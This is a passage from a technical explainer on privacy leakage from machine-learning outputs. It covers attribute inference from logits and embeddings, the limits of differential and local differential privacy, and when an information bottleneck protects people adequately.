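| What the attacker sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top 2 logits | 50% |
| Around 70 logits | 73% |
| Around 500 logits | 92% |
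| Around 500 logits, with only the top 20 for each answer visible | 58% |
| Best hidden layer | 94% |

This classifier could infer nothing about people from the top two logits, which correspond to "yes" and "no". With around 500 logits, the attacker did almost as well as with the model's internal state. With only the 20 highest scores, which is what many commercial services show customers, accuracy was 58%, so this restriction removed most of the leakage. Some of the leakage may come through the question. A picture that prompts a question about a surfboard probably has a person in it, and the scores may reveal what the question was about.

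Fedzechkina and colleagues also looked at intermediate predictions, using the tuned lens, a tool that converts the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. They recorded how the scores for "yes" and "no" changed from layer to layer, which gave the attacker as many numbers as the 70 or so final logits. A linear classifier did about equally well with either, at 75% and 73%, but a small neural network reached 90% from the intermediate predictions. Computing those predictions requires access to the model's internals, while ordinary customers can often see the final logits.

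In a second set of pictures, of simple coloured shapes, the scores also revealed properties of the object that the question had not mentioned, such as its size. An attacker trained on about 100 example queries beat chance on the tasks the researchers checked, even when it could see only the top 20 scores. A service that returns only the word reveals much less per query, but someone who asks the same question many times can estimate the probabilities of the more common answers.

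### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that a computation depends only slightly on any one record in a dataset. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

The parameter ε limits how much more likely a result can become because of one record, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. With ε = 1, seeing the trained model can raise that estimate to at most 73%. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is almost no restriction. A common way to get the guarantee is to limit how much each example can change the model at each training step, then add noise to the combined change.

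Differential privacy protects the people in the training data from the effects of their own participation. The model can still learn general patterns, such as how a disease appears in a scan, because thousands of records support them. Differential privacy also does not limit what the finished encoder reveals about a new patient, whose record was never in the training data. Samuelson writes that it does not necessarily remove correlations between a sensitive attribute and the features a useful model needs. In the comparison on eight datasets, attribute inference succeeded against five of the models with differential privacy. Several of these had ε near 8, so we can infer little about stricter settings from this test.

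Tai also tried differential privacy, on a classifier that used EEG embeddings to tell sleep from wakefulness. With ε = 4, the classifier's accuracy was 90.9%, almost the same as without privacy, and its advantage over one trained on random or shuffled embeddings was unchanged at 40 percentage points. With ε = 1, the advantage fell to 12 points and accuracy fell to 64.2%, where chance is 50%. Advantage and accuracy had to fall together because the attribute in this test was the task label itself, so the result does not show a conflict between privacy and usefulness. The noise affected only the classifier's training, so anyone who received the embeddings would have got them unchanged.

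A stricter version, local differential privacy, applies the guarantee to each person's released code. With δ = 0, it requires P(z|x) ≤ e^ε · P(z|x′) for every code z and every two inputs x and x′. The overall probability P(z) is an average of the probabilities for different inputs, so P(z|x) can't exceed e^ε · P(z) either. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

I(X;Z) ≤ ε nats, or about 1.44ε bits.

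Local differential privacy is therefore an information bottleneck that limits information about the task as well as about every attribute. With ε = 1, a code can carry at most 1.44 bits about anything. Carrying 100 useful bits requires an ε of at least 69, and at that level the guarantee no longer rules out the code revealing exactly who the person is.

### Where a bottleneck is good enough

A bottleneck protects best against someone who wants the original data and has little other information. If the inputs are rich, such as photographs or long recordings, and the code has a small, known number of bits, most inputs cannot be recovered exactly. An outsider who steals the codes but has no encoder, matching records or labels will also have trouble interpreting the codes. This protection is weaker if the thief can link the codes to named accounts, and it may disappear if the encoder leaks later.

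A bottleneck can also be good enough when the recipient is meant to learn the task label and the code carries little else. A phone that decides locally whether a photo was taken indoors and sends only the answer reveals at most one bit. For a richer code, the designer should test for conditional leakage, as the study of shared chest X-ray embeddings did, and use the strongest classifier available.

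A bottleneck is a poor defence against a recipient who can query the encoder and collect labelled examples. Many research partners can do both, as can anyone who receives embeddings from a public model. A recipient who keeps codes from known users can also link new codes to those users, and each additional code may reveal a little more. Publishing embeddings is riskier because nobody can withdraw them when a better attack appears, and better attacks have appeared against several voice anonymization systems. In these cases, the organization can restrict access to the codes, run the whole model itself and return only the answer, or accept that recipients may learn the attribute.
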